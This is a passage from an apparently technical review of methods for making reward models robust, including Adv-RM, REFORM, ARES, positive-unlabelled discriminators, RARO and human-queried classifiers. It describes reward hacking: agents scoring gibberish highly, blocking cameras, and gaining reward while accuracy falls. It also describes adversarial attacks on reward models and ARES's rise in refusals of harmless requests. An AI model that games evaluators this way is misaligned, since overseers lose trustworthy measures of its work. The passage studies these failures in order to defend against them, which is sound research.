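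The sample is also small. The standard error on the 79% is 5.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the share of failed pairs runs from about 10% to 32%. If a 21% rate held for the 1,000 pairs in a training set, up to 210 would have a doubtful label. A tie does less harm than a reversed preference, but it still teaches the reward model to prefer one response where people have no preference.

These figures may not apply to the reward models that were actually repaired. Bukharin and colleagues attacked the three large models but retrained separate ones with 8 billion parameters. In the synthetic setting, which used reward models of that size, the attacker's response had a lower gold reward than its partner in over 99% of cases. Those responses were the best of four attempts per prompt, chosen by disagreement, and the gold reward was itself a model. The labels there seem to have been correct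 much more often than 79% of the time, though it's hard to say how far human checks would confirm this.

It isn't clear that screening the labels with a language model would help. Annotators rated 83% of the attacks against Llama-Nemotron 70B successful, while Llama 405B rated only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples may also fool the language models used as judges. A developer who kept only the pairs that Llama 405B rated successful would have discarded about three quarters of them, even though most of the discarded pairs were probably labelled correctly.

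The mistakes are also likely to be systematic. With λ near 10, the attacker earns most of its reward by finding responses that the comparison model scores very low. Most such responses are bad, because there are many more ways to write a bad response than a good one. But a good response can also score very low if the comparison model unduly penalizes, say, very short answers. The new reward model would then learn the same bias, and collecting more pairs would strengthen it.

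### What the repair achieved

When Bukharin and colleagues trained agents on real preference data, agents using the retrained reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those using a conventional reward model. A rival method, RRM, which adds pairs made by taking responses from unrelated prompts, also did well, but its training was less stable.

The new reward model mostly extended how long training stayed safe. In the synthetic setting, the best gold reward that an agent reached at any point rose only slightly, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop could have got most of the benefit from the old reward model. Developers rarely know when to stop because they have no gold reward to watch, so a reward model that fails later and less severely is still useful.

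Ordinary accuracy barely changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0 on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank pairs correctly. Scores rose by 2.9 points on difficult chat questions and 1.3 on reasoning, but fell by 1.1 on easy chat and 0.3 on safety. This is a good result for a repair, because it suggests that training on about 1,000 automatically labelled pairs did no visible damage elsewhere, though it would be disappointing if the adversarial examples were supposed to bring the model closer to human values.

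Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute required, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Training a conventional reward model took 32 GPU-hours, and training an agent against it took 192. Each Adv-RM round adds another 192 for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model.

### Why more examples made things worse

In Adv-RM's experiments, agents did best when the reward model was trained on around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and larger numbers reduced the agents' final performance. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the examples because they were too similar.

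This is plausible given how the attacker learns. Once it finds a trick that works, reinforcement learning makes that trick more likely, and the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a different one. If the trick is to leave out punctuation, a few hundred examples are enough to teach a reward model that missing punctuation shouldn't earn a high score. Thousands more add little information but still contribute to the loss, and the easiest way to reduce the loss further may be to treat missing punctuation as proof of a bad response. The reward model might then give a low score to a good poem that has no punctuation.

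Later work on attacks against chatbots found the same narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared the variety of a trained attacker's outputs with that of the same model before training. In three runs, the attackers ended with 61% to 63% of their original variety, although their success rate kept rising. Success rates are therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker is still producing useful training data.

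Making the attacker's wording more random doesn't seem to fix this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tried two methods that encourage a more even spread of word choices, but neither restored variety in the attacker's strategies, and one cut attack success by about ten percentage points. The paper suggests rewarding differences in meaning or strategy directly. Adv-RM gets some variety by attacking a new reward model each round, on which the old tricks no longer work. But its gains were minimal after two rounds, so that source of variety ran out quickly.

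### Errors that both models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if every reward model in use mistakes it for a good one. How often this happens depends on how similar the models are. In the synthetic setting, the target and the comparison model started from the same language model and trained on the same data, differing only in the random order in which they saw it, so they probably shared many mistakes. For two of the three leading reward models, the comparison model was developed separately or was a different size. This should reduce the number of shared mistakes, though nobody knows by how much.

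Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and can't reveal. Suppose there are J reward models, and each one's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u of its own. Then

- the variance of the error in their average score is Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- their expected disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J.

The shared part appears only in the first expression, and adding models does not reduce it. With ten models, if Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, the average score has an error variance of 0.55 and the disagreement is 0.45. If the models share no errors but Var(u) is 2, the disagreement is four times as large, at 1.8, but the average is more trustworthy because its error variance is only 0.2.

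Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be recovered from the scores alone. Suppose every reward model gives flattering answers an extra point. People may really find those answers one point better, or the models may all overrate flattery by one point. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside information about quality, such as ground truth or a human judgement.

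More models help if their errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unbiased reward models, the agent's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many models. But the paper warns that developers often fine-tune all the models from the same base, which may correlate their errors, and an ensemble with correlated errors fails to eliminate reward hacking.

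In practice, agents do find errors that evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, with a group of evaluators judging its solutions. The model's accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the group's reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator. The model seems to have learned strategies that earned reward from all the evaluators without being correct. Adv-RM's attacker would not have been trained to look for those strategies, because they cause no disagreement.

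### Letting the reward model search for its own failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) introduces REFORM, which uses two language models. One is trained on the original human preferences and the other on the same data with every preference reversed, so the first is supposed to write good responses and the second bad ones. Choosing which model writes a response sets its label before the search starts, so REFORM doesn't need a comparison model.

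At each step, the writer proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and REFORM picks one using the reward model's score for the text so far and a term meant to keep the text fluent. REFORM favors low scores with the good writer, to find good responses that the reward model underrates, and high scores with the bad writer. Because REFORM picks only from the writer's most likely tokens, the response should remain good or bad as intended, which Pathmanathan and Huang call preserving the preference class.

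The search for underrated responses is a real advantage over Adv-RM, which only collects false positives, because ordinary training tends to hide false negatives.

REFORM uses only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. It chooses these pairs because earlier work by Pathmanathan and others found that they have a large influence on what a reward model learns. It generates variants of both responses in each pair and keeps those that reverse the reward model's ranking. The new training sets are about 10% larger than the originals. The Anthropic Helpful–Harmless set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM used 340,296.

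To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang altered test responses by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting them in capitals. They then measured how much the reward model's accuracy dropped. REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, although it did slightly worse on capitals. It also slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pairs, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

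Accuracy fell much further when the existing reward model was trained on the new examples alone, dropping to 51.5% on the second dataset, barely better than guessing. Starting again with the old and new data together avoided this. Adversarial pairs evidently don't represent people's general preferences well, even when they are useful as corrections.

The label can be wrong in several ways. A model trained on reversed preferences may still write a good response to a harmless question. A model trained on the original preferences will learn any mistakes in them. Steering can also change other qualities of a response but not the one that defines its class.

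In one of the paper's examples, someone asks what to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. The preferred answer in the data suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. REFORM's "good" variant refuses to help, in garbled English, and the reward model scores it well below the rejected answer. REFORM treats this as a mistake by the reward model, so the corrected pair would rank the garbled refusal higher. That is defensible if harm is the only concern, but the question was harmless, and many people would rank the two answers as the reward model did.

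Pathmanathan and Huang checked whether variants kept their class by asking Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to rate how harmful the variants were, which wouldn't catch this sort of problem. They suggest that developers could have people label the new examples, and they don't claim the result is robust to every kind of change. REFORM also adds to the risk by starting its search from the confidently ranked pairs, where a wrong label does the most damage.

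### Repairing the agent as well

Repairing a reward model doesn't by itself change an agent that has already learned bad behavior. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed largely at Amazon, that repairs both. A language model writes harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. The agent also answers each request, and a separate judge model rates how harmful the agent's answer is.

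The worst failure is when the agent writes a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, because training would then reinforce it. It is less serious when the reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer that the agent wouldn't have written, or when the agent writes one and the reward model gives it a low score. ARES retrains the reward model on the harmful answers that it scored highly, mixed with ordinary data. Only then does it train the agent against the new reward model, since training against the old one would reinforce the same mistakes.

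The agent in the main experiment was small, with 1.7 billion parameters. The share of its responses that the judge rated completely safe changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Before | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |

ARES used about 4,000 examples, compared with about 10,800 in the general safety dataset, so examples aimed at a system's own weaknesses seem to be more useful than generic ones. When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, 4.3% of attempts exposed a failure, down from 63.5%. One full pass took about 13 hours on eight GPUs.

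As a side effect, refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. Without extra training data designed to prevent them, the figure was 19%. Negative examples about safety teach a reward model to favor caution, and it needs similar-looking positive examples to learn when caution is unwarranted. Liang and colleagues think removing the last 4.3% of failures would make the agent refuse too much, because people could reasonably disagree about whether many of them are harmful.

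ARES has better evidence about its labels than Adv-RM. Three security researchers checked a sample of 100 responses and agreed with 96% of the judge's "unsafe" labels and all of its "safe" ones. The comparison with Adv-RM's 79% isn't quite fair, because deciding whether a response is dangerous is easier than deciding which of two responses is better. Liang and colleagues accept that the system can be no better than its judge. They argue that the judge has no part in the repair itself, since the agent trains against the reward model's scores. However, the judge selects the failures used in the repair and also measures the final safety rates, so both would miss any kind of harm that it doesn't detect.

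### Repairs that don't carry over

When Adv-RM's attack stops working after two rounds, it means only that one kind of attacker, with one comparison model, can't find any more failures, and other attackers still might. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Adv-RM's repaired models were never tested against standard attacks from the research literature. They also used their own methods to test how well protection against one attack carries over to another.

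They don't need a second model to label their examples. They take a response people rejected and make small edits to it, such as swapping letters or replacing words. These edits are very unlikely to make it better than the response people preferred, so the reward model is wrong if it scores the edited response higher. They also insert unrelated sentences into good responses, which shouldn't raise the score.

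Training against one type of change often gave little protection against another. Combining several training methods worked best, but how much it helped depended on the attack. With a large search budget, simple edits pushed a rejected response above the preferred one in 93% of cases before combined training and 63% after. When a language model proposed replacement words that fitted the context, the rate fell only from 99% to 97%, although successful attacks needed more edits. Agents trained with the combined reward model did somewhat better than those trained with the ordinary one. A judge model preferred their answers about 46% of the time and the other agents' answers 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest ties. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method fully protected against any attack.

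Current reward models still have many blind spots to repair. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got a reward model ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark to score gibberish above GPT-5's reference answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases.

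## The objection that an agent's output is unlabelled, not bad

Adv-RM and REFORM label an output as bad only for a specific reason, such as a second reward model's low score. A simpler rule is to label everything the agent produces as bad. This rule also best prevents collusion in an oversight league. Roboticists used it years before Bricman proposed leagues, and it often worked. The main objection to it also comes from robotics. As an agent learns, more of its work is good, so its output is an unlabelled mixture of good and bad.

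### The case for counting everything as bad

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains an agent to copy an expert without a hand-written reward. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's states (snapshots of the situation, such as camera images) from the agent's. As in the music system, the agent's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) criticise the labelling rule but accept that GAIL can learn complex behaviour from complex data.

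The rule's main advantage is that it closes loopholes as the agent finds them. Any useless state that the evaluator scores highly soon enters training as a negative example.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, used this to protect a success classifier, which is an evaluator that judges whether a task is complete. Their method, VICE, doesn't need an expert to demonstrate the task. It needs only examples of the finished result, such as images of a block at its destination. It then works as follows:

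1. Run the current agent and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the success examples from these records.
3. Train the agent on the discriminator's score, then return to step 1.

An alternative is to train a classifier once, with states from a randomly acting agent as the negatives, and then freeze it. Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal, and pushing an object with a robot arm. They also trained an agent on the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

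| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress with the frozen classifier. In a variant where it had to reach the goal only once, it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than it started, compared with 0.62 metres for VICE. VICE also beat the true signal on two tasks, probably because its score rises gradually as the agent gets closer, whereas the true signal gives no reward until the agent arrives.

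This is good evidence against freezing the classifier. It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the fresh negatives, because VICE also uses a special form of discriminator and the experiment didn't test the two changes separately.

### Why good outputs survive at first

Under this rule, every success by the agent enters training as a mislabelled negative. This need not ruin training, because successes also appear among the positives, and the discriminator learns from how often they appear in each set.

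Suppose that the reference examples are all successes, that a share g of the agent's outputs are successes, and that nothing else distinguishes the two sources. For every success among the references there are g among the agent's outputs, so the best discriminator gives a success

D = 1/(1 + g).

When the agent succeeds 2% of the time, a success scores 0.98. When it always succeeds, a success scores 0.5. A failure would score 0 at either success rate, because failures never appear among the references. In this idealised case, mislabelling the agent's successes as negatives lowers their score but never puts it below that of failures.

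VICE's discriminator also makes some allowance for the agent's own habits. It has the fixed form

D = p(x, a) / (p(x, a) + π(a | x)),

where π(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state x, and p is the part that training adjusts. Suppose p is 0.2 for some good action. If the agent takes it 10% of the time, D is 0.67, and if the agent takes it 80% of the time, D is 0.2. The fall in D comes entirely from the agent's behaviour, and p doesn't have to change. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which works out as log p − log π. The last part encourages the agent to vary its actions, and p carries what the discriminator has learned about success.

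This corrects for how likely the agent is to choose an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. For a language model that answers a prompt in a single step, the correction would be complete, since the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. But the best value of p would then be the answer's probability under the reference source, which still doesn't measure the answer's quality.

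### What the evaluator learns once the agent is good

The idealised case assumes that the two sources differ only in success, but in practice they always differ in other ways too. Xu and Denil argue that when an agent often succeeds, success does little to distinguish the two sources, so the discriminator relies on features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting.

Suppose that 90% of the expert's demonstrations took place in warm light and 10% in cool light, while the agent's proportions are the other way round. Lighting has no effect on success. The best discriminator then gives these scores:

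| Agent's success rate | Success in warm light | Success in cool light |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At first the lighting hardly affects the score, because failure is a much better clue that an output came from the agent. By the time the agent succeeds 60% of the time, two equally good results score 0.94 and 0.16 depending on the lighting, and the agent gets more reward by seeking warm light than by doing the task more reliably.

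Training pushes the discriminator in this direction because using irrelevant cues can lower its loss. Without such cues, its lowest possible loss on one reference plus one output from the agent is 0.10 when the agent succeeds 2% of the time, 1.06 at 60% and 1.39 at 100%. A feature that perfectly identified the source would reduce this loss to zero, so the benefit of finding one grows about 14-fold as the agent's success rate rises from 2% to 100%. If the discriminator does find one, it scores all of the agent's outputs at 0, whether they succeed or fail, and the agent can no longer learn anything from the score.

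Flexible evaluators can also separate demonstrations from the agent's output without a consistent cue. With only fifty demonstrations, a neural network can memorise them and reject everything else.

Earlier remedies made it harder for the discriminator to tell the agent's output from the demonstrations by limiting its size, restricting the information it received, or randomly altering its input images. Xu and Denil think these remedies don't fix the underlying problem. Demonstrations are usually meant to get a task done, so the discriminator should separate success from failure, and the agent's output contains both.

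### Treating the agent's output as a mixture

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on good examples plus an unlabelled mixture of good and bad outputs. It works because developers can calculate the average loss on the bad outputs without knowing which ones they are.

Let η be the share of the agent's outputs that are successes, as the developers estimate it. Write E_P for an average over the references, E_N for an average over the agent's failures, and E_U for an average over everything the agent produces. If someone had labelled the failures, the natural loss would be

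η·E_P[−log D] + (1 − η)·E_N[−log(1 − D)].

Nobody can compute the second term directly. But the agent's output is a mixture of successes and failures, so if its successes look like the references,

E_U[−log(1 − D)] = η·E_P[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η)·E_N[−log(1 − D)].

Moving one term across gives the missing quantity:

(1 − η)·E_N[−log(1 − D)] = E_U[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_P[−log(1 − D)].

Substituting this into the original loss leaves only averages that developers can compute:

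η·E_P[−log D] + E_U[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_P[−log(1 − D)].

The loss penalises high scores for everything the agent produces, then subtracts the part of that penalty due to successes, which it estimates from the references.

Subtracting the references' share of the loss can make the estimated loss on failures negative, even though the true loss can't be. A neural network can memorise the references and score them near 1, which makes −log(1 − D) on them very large. If η is 0.5, the references score 0.999 and the agent's outputs score 0.1, the estimated loss on failures is 0.11 − 0.5 × 6.91, or about −3.35. The network could keep lowering this estimate indefinitely by pushing the references' scores closer to 1.

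Xu and Denil therefore use a non-negative version from earlier work by Kiryo and others:

η·E_P[−log D] + max(−β, E_U[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_P[−log(1 − D)]).

The small allowance β accounts for noise in estimates from small batches of data. Xu and Denil set it to zero in five of their six settings. Once the estimate falls below −β, the training step pushes it back up, so memorising no longer lowers the loss.

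The correction works perfectly if η is right. Suppose again that the references always succeed, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the sources. For successes, the corrected loss puts a weight of η on scoring high and 0.6 − η on scoring low, so the best score is η/0.6 for η up to 0.6. Failures score 0. The table compares this with an ordinary discriminator and shows what happens if the agent later succeeds every time.

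| Evaluator | Score for a success, agent succeeds 60% of the time | Score for a success, agent always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminator | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Corrected, η equal to the true share | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrected, η = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Corrected, η = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

When η is correct, a discriminator that scores successes 1 and failures 0 has zero loss, so using the lighting can't improve it. If η is too low, some loss remains that the discriminator can reduce by using the lighting. With η set to 0.3, a success gets a lower score than it would with no correction at all.

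Setting η too high makes the discriminator lenient. With η at 0.8 and β at zero, the amount subtracted from the loss is so large that a discriminator scoring successes at 0.9999 could score failures as high as 0.99 without penalty.

The remedy requires developers to know what share of the agent's outputs are good, though not which ones, and that share changes throughout training. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the share, η, should rise as the agent improves, but they keep η fixed. They mention methods that estimate it from the unlabelled data. Developers could also estimate it by checking a random sample of outputs. If the true share were 60%, about 370 checks would usually give an estimate within 5 percentage points, but developers would have to repeat the sampling as the agent improved.

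The derivation also assumes that the agent's successes look like the references, and no value of η can correct for cases where they don't. A good output unlike any reference never appears among the positives, so nothing in the loss separates it from a failure. Xu and Denil concede something similar, writing that the loss only encourages the discriminator to accept some proportion of the agent's output. Which outputs it accepts depends on how the network happens to generalise. This may not matter much for robots stacking blocks, because successful stacks look alike. It matters far more for an oversight league, which never gets new positives.

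### What the correction achieved on robots

Xu and Denil tested the correction on a simulated walking figure and a simulated robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one block on another. The evaluators took only small camera images as input and learned from 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking.

All the methods did nearly as well as the expert at walking, so treating all of the agent's output as bad doesn't always hurt performance. On the lifting task, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the agent never learned. Randomly altering the images let GAIL learn, but the corrected version learned faster and finished close to the expert. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better, though it didn't reach the best possible performance.

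The most direct evidence comes from demonstrations that Xu and Denil kept out of training. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator continued to class its training demonstrations as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones, evidently because it was learning to recognise particular recordings. The corrected discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both sets throughout. Both discriminators rejected nearly all of a set of known failures.

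As expected from the arithmetic, the discriminator classed everything as failure when η was low and everything as success when it was high. The best values were 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Xu and Denil found them by trying several values and, presumably, checking how well each resulting agent did the task. A developer with no independent measure of success couldn't choose η this way.

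They also used the correction to limit how much agents could exploit an ordinary reward model. They trained the discriminator to recognise states on which the reward model was reliable, using the reward model's training data as positives and the agent's states as unlabelled data. The agent got no reward in states that the discriminator scored at 0.5 or less. Without this check, the lifting agent earned high rewards after dropping the banana, because its gripper was out of the camera's view, and the stacking agent learned to block the camera's view of all the objects. Treating the agent's states as negatives instead made the predicted rewards on the lifting task too low. The corrected discriminator had the smallest errors.

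A follow-up paper, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020), suggests that η doesn't have to be exact. The researchers trained robot-arm agents entirely on stored recordings and set η to 0.5 for every task, although about 25% of the episodes were successful. On a sliding task, agents averaged a return of 214 with the correction, 173 without it, and 312 when trained on the true reward. On the banana-stacking task, they averaged 257 with the correction, 232 without it, and 300 with the true reward. Labelling every recorded state from outside the demonstrations as worth zero, as a fully overfitted discriminator would, gave 58 on sliding and 208 on banana stacking. Because η refers to single states rather than whole episodes, 0.5 may have been closer to the correct value than the 25% success rate suggests.

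Żołna and colleagues also tried TRAIL, which tests directly whether the discriminator is learning to identify the source of the images. The first ten images of an episode contain no information about success because the robot hasn't done anything yet. If the discriminator can tell which source they came from, it must be using something irrelevant, and TRAIL trains it to stop. TRAIL did about as well as the η correction on the sliding task (224) but worse than no correction on banana stacking (178).

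### Whether language models have the same problem

Several recent systems train a language model against a critic that distinguishes expert answers from the model's own. The failure Xu and Denil described occurs in these systems, but its severity depends on what input the critic receives.

The best case for the simple rule is now a method called RAL. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to estimate whether an answer came from the references or the agent, and used that estimate as the agent's only reward. They expected superficial cues to fade by themselves, because once the agent matches the references in length and wording, those features no longer reveal the source and the discriminator has to rely on deeper differences.

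With enough training, agents trained against a capable enough discriminator matched agents trained by reinforcement learning with a program that checked their answers. This held on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions in code, and converting a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula. On the coding task, agents trained against a 32-billion-parameter discriminator overtook those trained with the checker after 4,000 steps.

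These tasks are close to the idealised case. A multiplication has one right answer, and the agent's copy of it is identical to the reference. The right answer therefore scores 1/(1 + g), a wrong one scores 0, and there is no equivalent of lighting. Bou and colleagues point out that short, constrained answers leave little room for style. The falling score also does little harm, because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, so scores of 0.5 and 0 have the same effect as scores of 1 and 0. When every answer in a group is good, however, the rescaling can turn a trivial difference in score into a strong preference.

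Bou and colleagues' experiments with longer text show a discriminator learning to recognise the source of the references. They asked the agent for a credible research abstract without naming a subject, but all the references were biomedical, and the agent learned to write biomedical abstracts. The researchers count this as a success, which it is if the aim is to match the references, but an excellent physics abstract would presumably have scored badly. In another experiment, the agent wrote grant proposal abstracts from the proposals' titles. Scientists found these harder to distinguish from real abstracts than ones written by leading language models, but this test also measures resemblance to the source more than quality.

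The problem is much more visible when the critic reads the agent's full reasoning, which contains many stylistic cues that the critic can learn. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested two ways of labelling the agent's solutions, using a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. When all the agent's solutions were labelled negative and the expert's positive, the agent solved 31% of the problems. When the agent's solutions were labelled positive if their final answer matched the expert's, it solved 56%, and the correlation between the critic's reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

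The paper then added damaged copies of the expert's solutions as negatives, with changed numbers or arithmetic signs. These have the expert's style but faulty reasoning, so style predicts the label poorly. The critic's correlation with correctness rose further, to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The share of problems solved barely changed, but the critic became better at picking the best of several solutions.

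Matching the agent's answers against an expert's solves the labelling problem more directly than η does, because it identifies which of the agent's outputs are probably good. But it requires something close to ground truth, which a league about human values lacks. On a mathematics problem, checking agreement with an expert's answer is nearly the same as checking correctness, although the paper describes its method as needing no external verifier.

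*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that can be used without matching answers. Its critic compares an expert answer with an agent answer and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. Cai and colleagues found that the rewards became noisy when the critic judged single answers. They argue that such a critic ends up guessing as the agent approaches the expert's level.

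For mathematics, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for a mistake. If its guess has a probability c of being right, the expected reward for guessing is c, so calling a tie is better when c is below 0.55. The critic therefore has no reason to use a cue that gives it only a slight edge, although it would still gain from a strong cue, such as an obvious difference in style. The tie option serves a similar purpose to η, but the critic judges whether the agent has matched the expert in each pair, so developers don't have to supply the share of matches. The exact reward for a tie doesn't seem to matter much, since accuracy on validation problems stayed between 40.7% and 42.0% as the critic's tie reward varied from 0.52 to 0.60.

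Removing parts of the method from a 1.5-billion-parameter model had these effects on test accuracy:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges single answers | 36.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of the tie option alone is uncertain. Without the store of past answers, the agent cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting.

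Ties can also hide wrong answers. The critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time. If the agent was right about as often in training as on the test, at least 29 of every 70 ties involved a wrong answer from the agent, which received a reward of 0.6 for each. This may be part of why RARO still does worse than training with a real checker. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 57.5% on the same mathematics test, while training with a checker scored 66.2%.

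Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poems, with published poems as the expert answers. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the published one 25% of the time, up from 1.2% before training. But the rewards of both the agent and the critic swung up and down during training, and so did the score on validation poems, despite an upward trend. Cai and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was harmful instability and how much came from the many equally good ways to write a poem.

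## The case for taking labels from outside the contest

Treating all of an agent's output as bad becomes less accurate as the agent improves, and correcting for the share of good outputs doesn't identify which ones are good. Developers can instead use the agent to find cases to examine, since training drives it towards outputs that the evaluator scores highly, and take the labels from outside the contest. Those labels can come from a person who looks at the output or from a correct answer that the developers already have.

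An agent in training produces thousands of high-scoring outputs, but a person has time to look at only a few. Dividing the work between them therefore depends on picking the outputs that matter most.

### Asking a person about the top-scoring case

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, added human answers to VICE, which counts every state the agent visits as a negative. VICE has only the positives it starts with, and according to Singh and colleagues it usually needs around 50,000 of them when the input is images. Their version, VICE-RAQ, needed only 80 on a real robot. (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries.) It trains the classifier and the agent in turn, as VICE does, and adds two steps:

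1. At fixed intervals, take the state that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, out of all those visited since the last question, and show it to a person.
2. If the person calls it a success, add it to the positives.

A "no" answer changes nothing, because the state is already among the negatives. The questions help only by adding new positives, which an oversight league lacks, and this also corrects some mislabelled negatives.

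The newly added state also stays among the negatives, but this does little harm. Suppose there are 90 positives and 6,200 visited states, and training draws equally from the two groups. The state makes up 1/90 of the positives and 1/6,200 of the negatives, so an ordinary discriminator's best score for it is 6,200/(6,200 + 90), or 0.986.

Singh and colleagues also tested the questions without VICE. This simpler method, RAQ, starts from labelled successes and failures, doesn't count the agent's other states as negatives, and stores both "yes" and "no" answers.

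The usual advice in active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, is to label the examples the classifier is least certain about. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. It suits a classifier that has to be accurate everywhere, but they wanted to stop the agent from exploiting false positives.

Suppose the classifier gives one state a success probability of 0.97 and another 0.5. The agent will try to reach states like the first. If that state is really a failure, the agent is learning to fail, and a "no" stored by RAQ pushes the score down with a weight of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for the uncertain state. If it is a success, the developers gain a positive, which is harder to get than a negative in most tasks. The argument is convincing, but the published experiments didn't compare asking about high-scoring states with asking about uncertain ones.

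VICE-RAQ also queries people only about top-scoring states. A success that looks unlike any of the examples may get a low score, so nobody is asked about it and VICE-RAQ keeps treating it as a failure.

### What the robot experiments found

Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The agent and the classifier received only camera images as input. The table shows success rates over ten trials per task.

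| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | VICE (agent's negatives alone) | RAQ (questions alone) | VICE-RAQ (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, and the person judged at most about one state in 250. Only the combination of the agent's states and the person's answers worked on all three tasks. The states gave the classifier thousands of negatives without anyone having to label them, and the answers kept it from rejecting successes.

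Ten trials can reveal only large differences in success rate. After ten successes in ten trials, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 69% to 100%. After six it runs from 26% to 88%, and after none from 0% to 31%. The gap between 100% and 0% is therefore much too large to be luck, but the gap between 100% and 60% might be, since two equally reliable agents would differ by that much about 9% of the time.

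A larger uncertainty is how much the outcome varies between training runs. The figures seem to come from one trained agent per method and task, so more trials of those agents wouldn't remove it. In simulation, Singh and colleagues trained five agents with each method, and the results of VICE and RAQ varied a lot. VICE solved a simulated version of the pushing task in all five runs, although it never succeeded on the real one. VICE-RAQ did best, or about as well as the best method, on every simulated task, and it opened a cabinet door nearly 100% of the time, while some runs of VICE and RAQ failed. There is good evidence that the combination is more reliable, but the exact gaps in the table are much less certain.

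### Human labels in later robot systems

Many robotics developers still use human labels, but they often collect them before training starts. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steered the robot through each task and clicked a button to mark successes. For some tasks, the researchers recorded extra false positives and false negatives to improve the classifier. *PAKT* (2026) collected about 3,000 negatives and 1,500 positives per task, deliberately including near misses such as a part inserted only halfway, and then froze the classifier. This approach is sensible and takes little effort, but it relies on people to guess in advance which failures will look like success.

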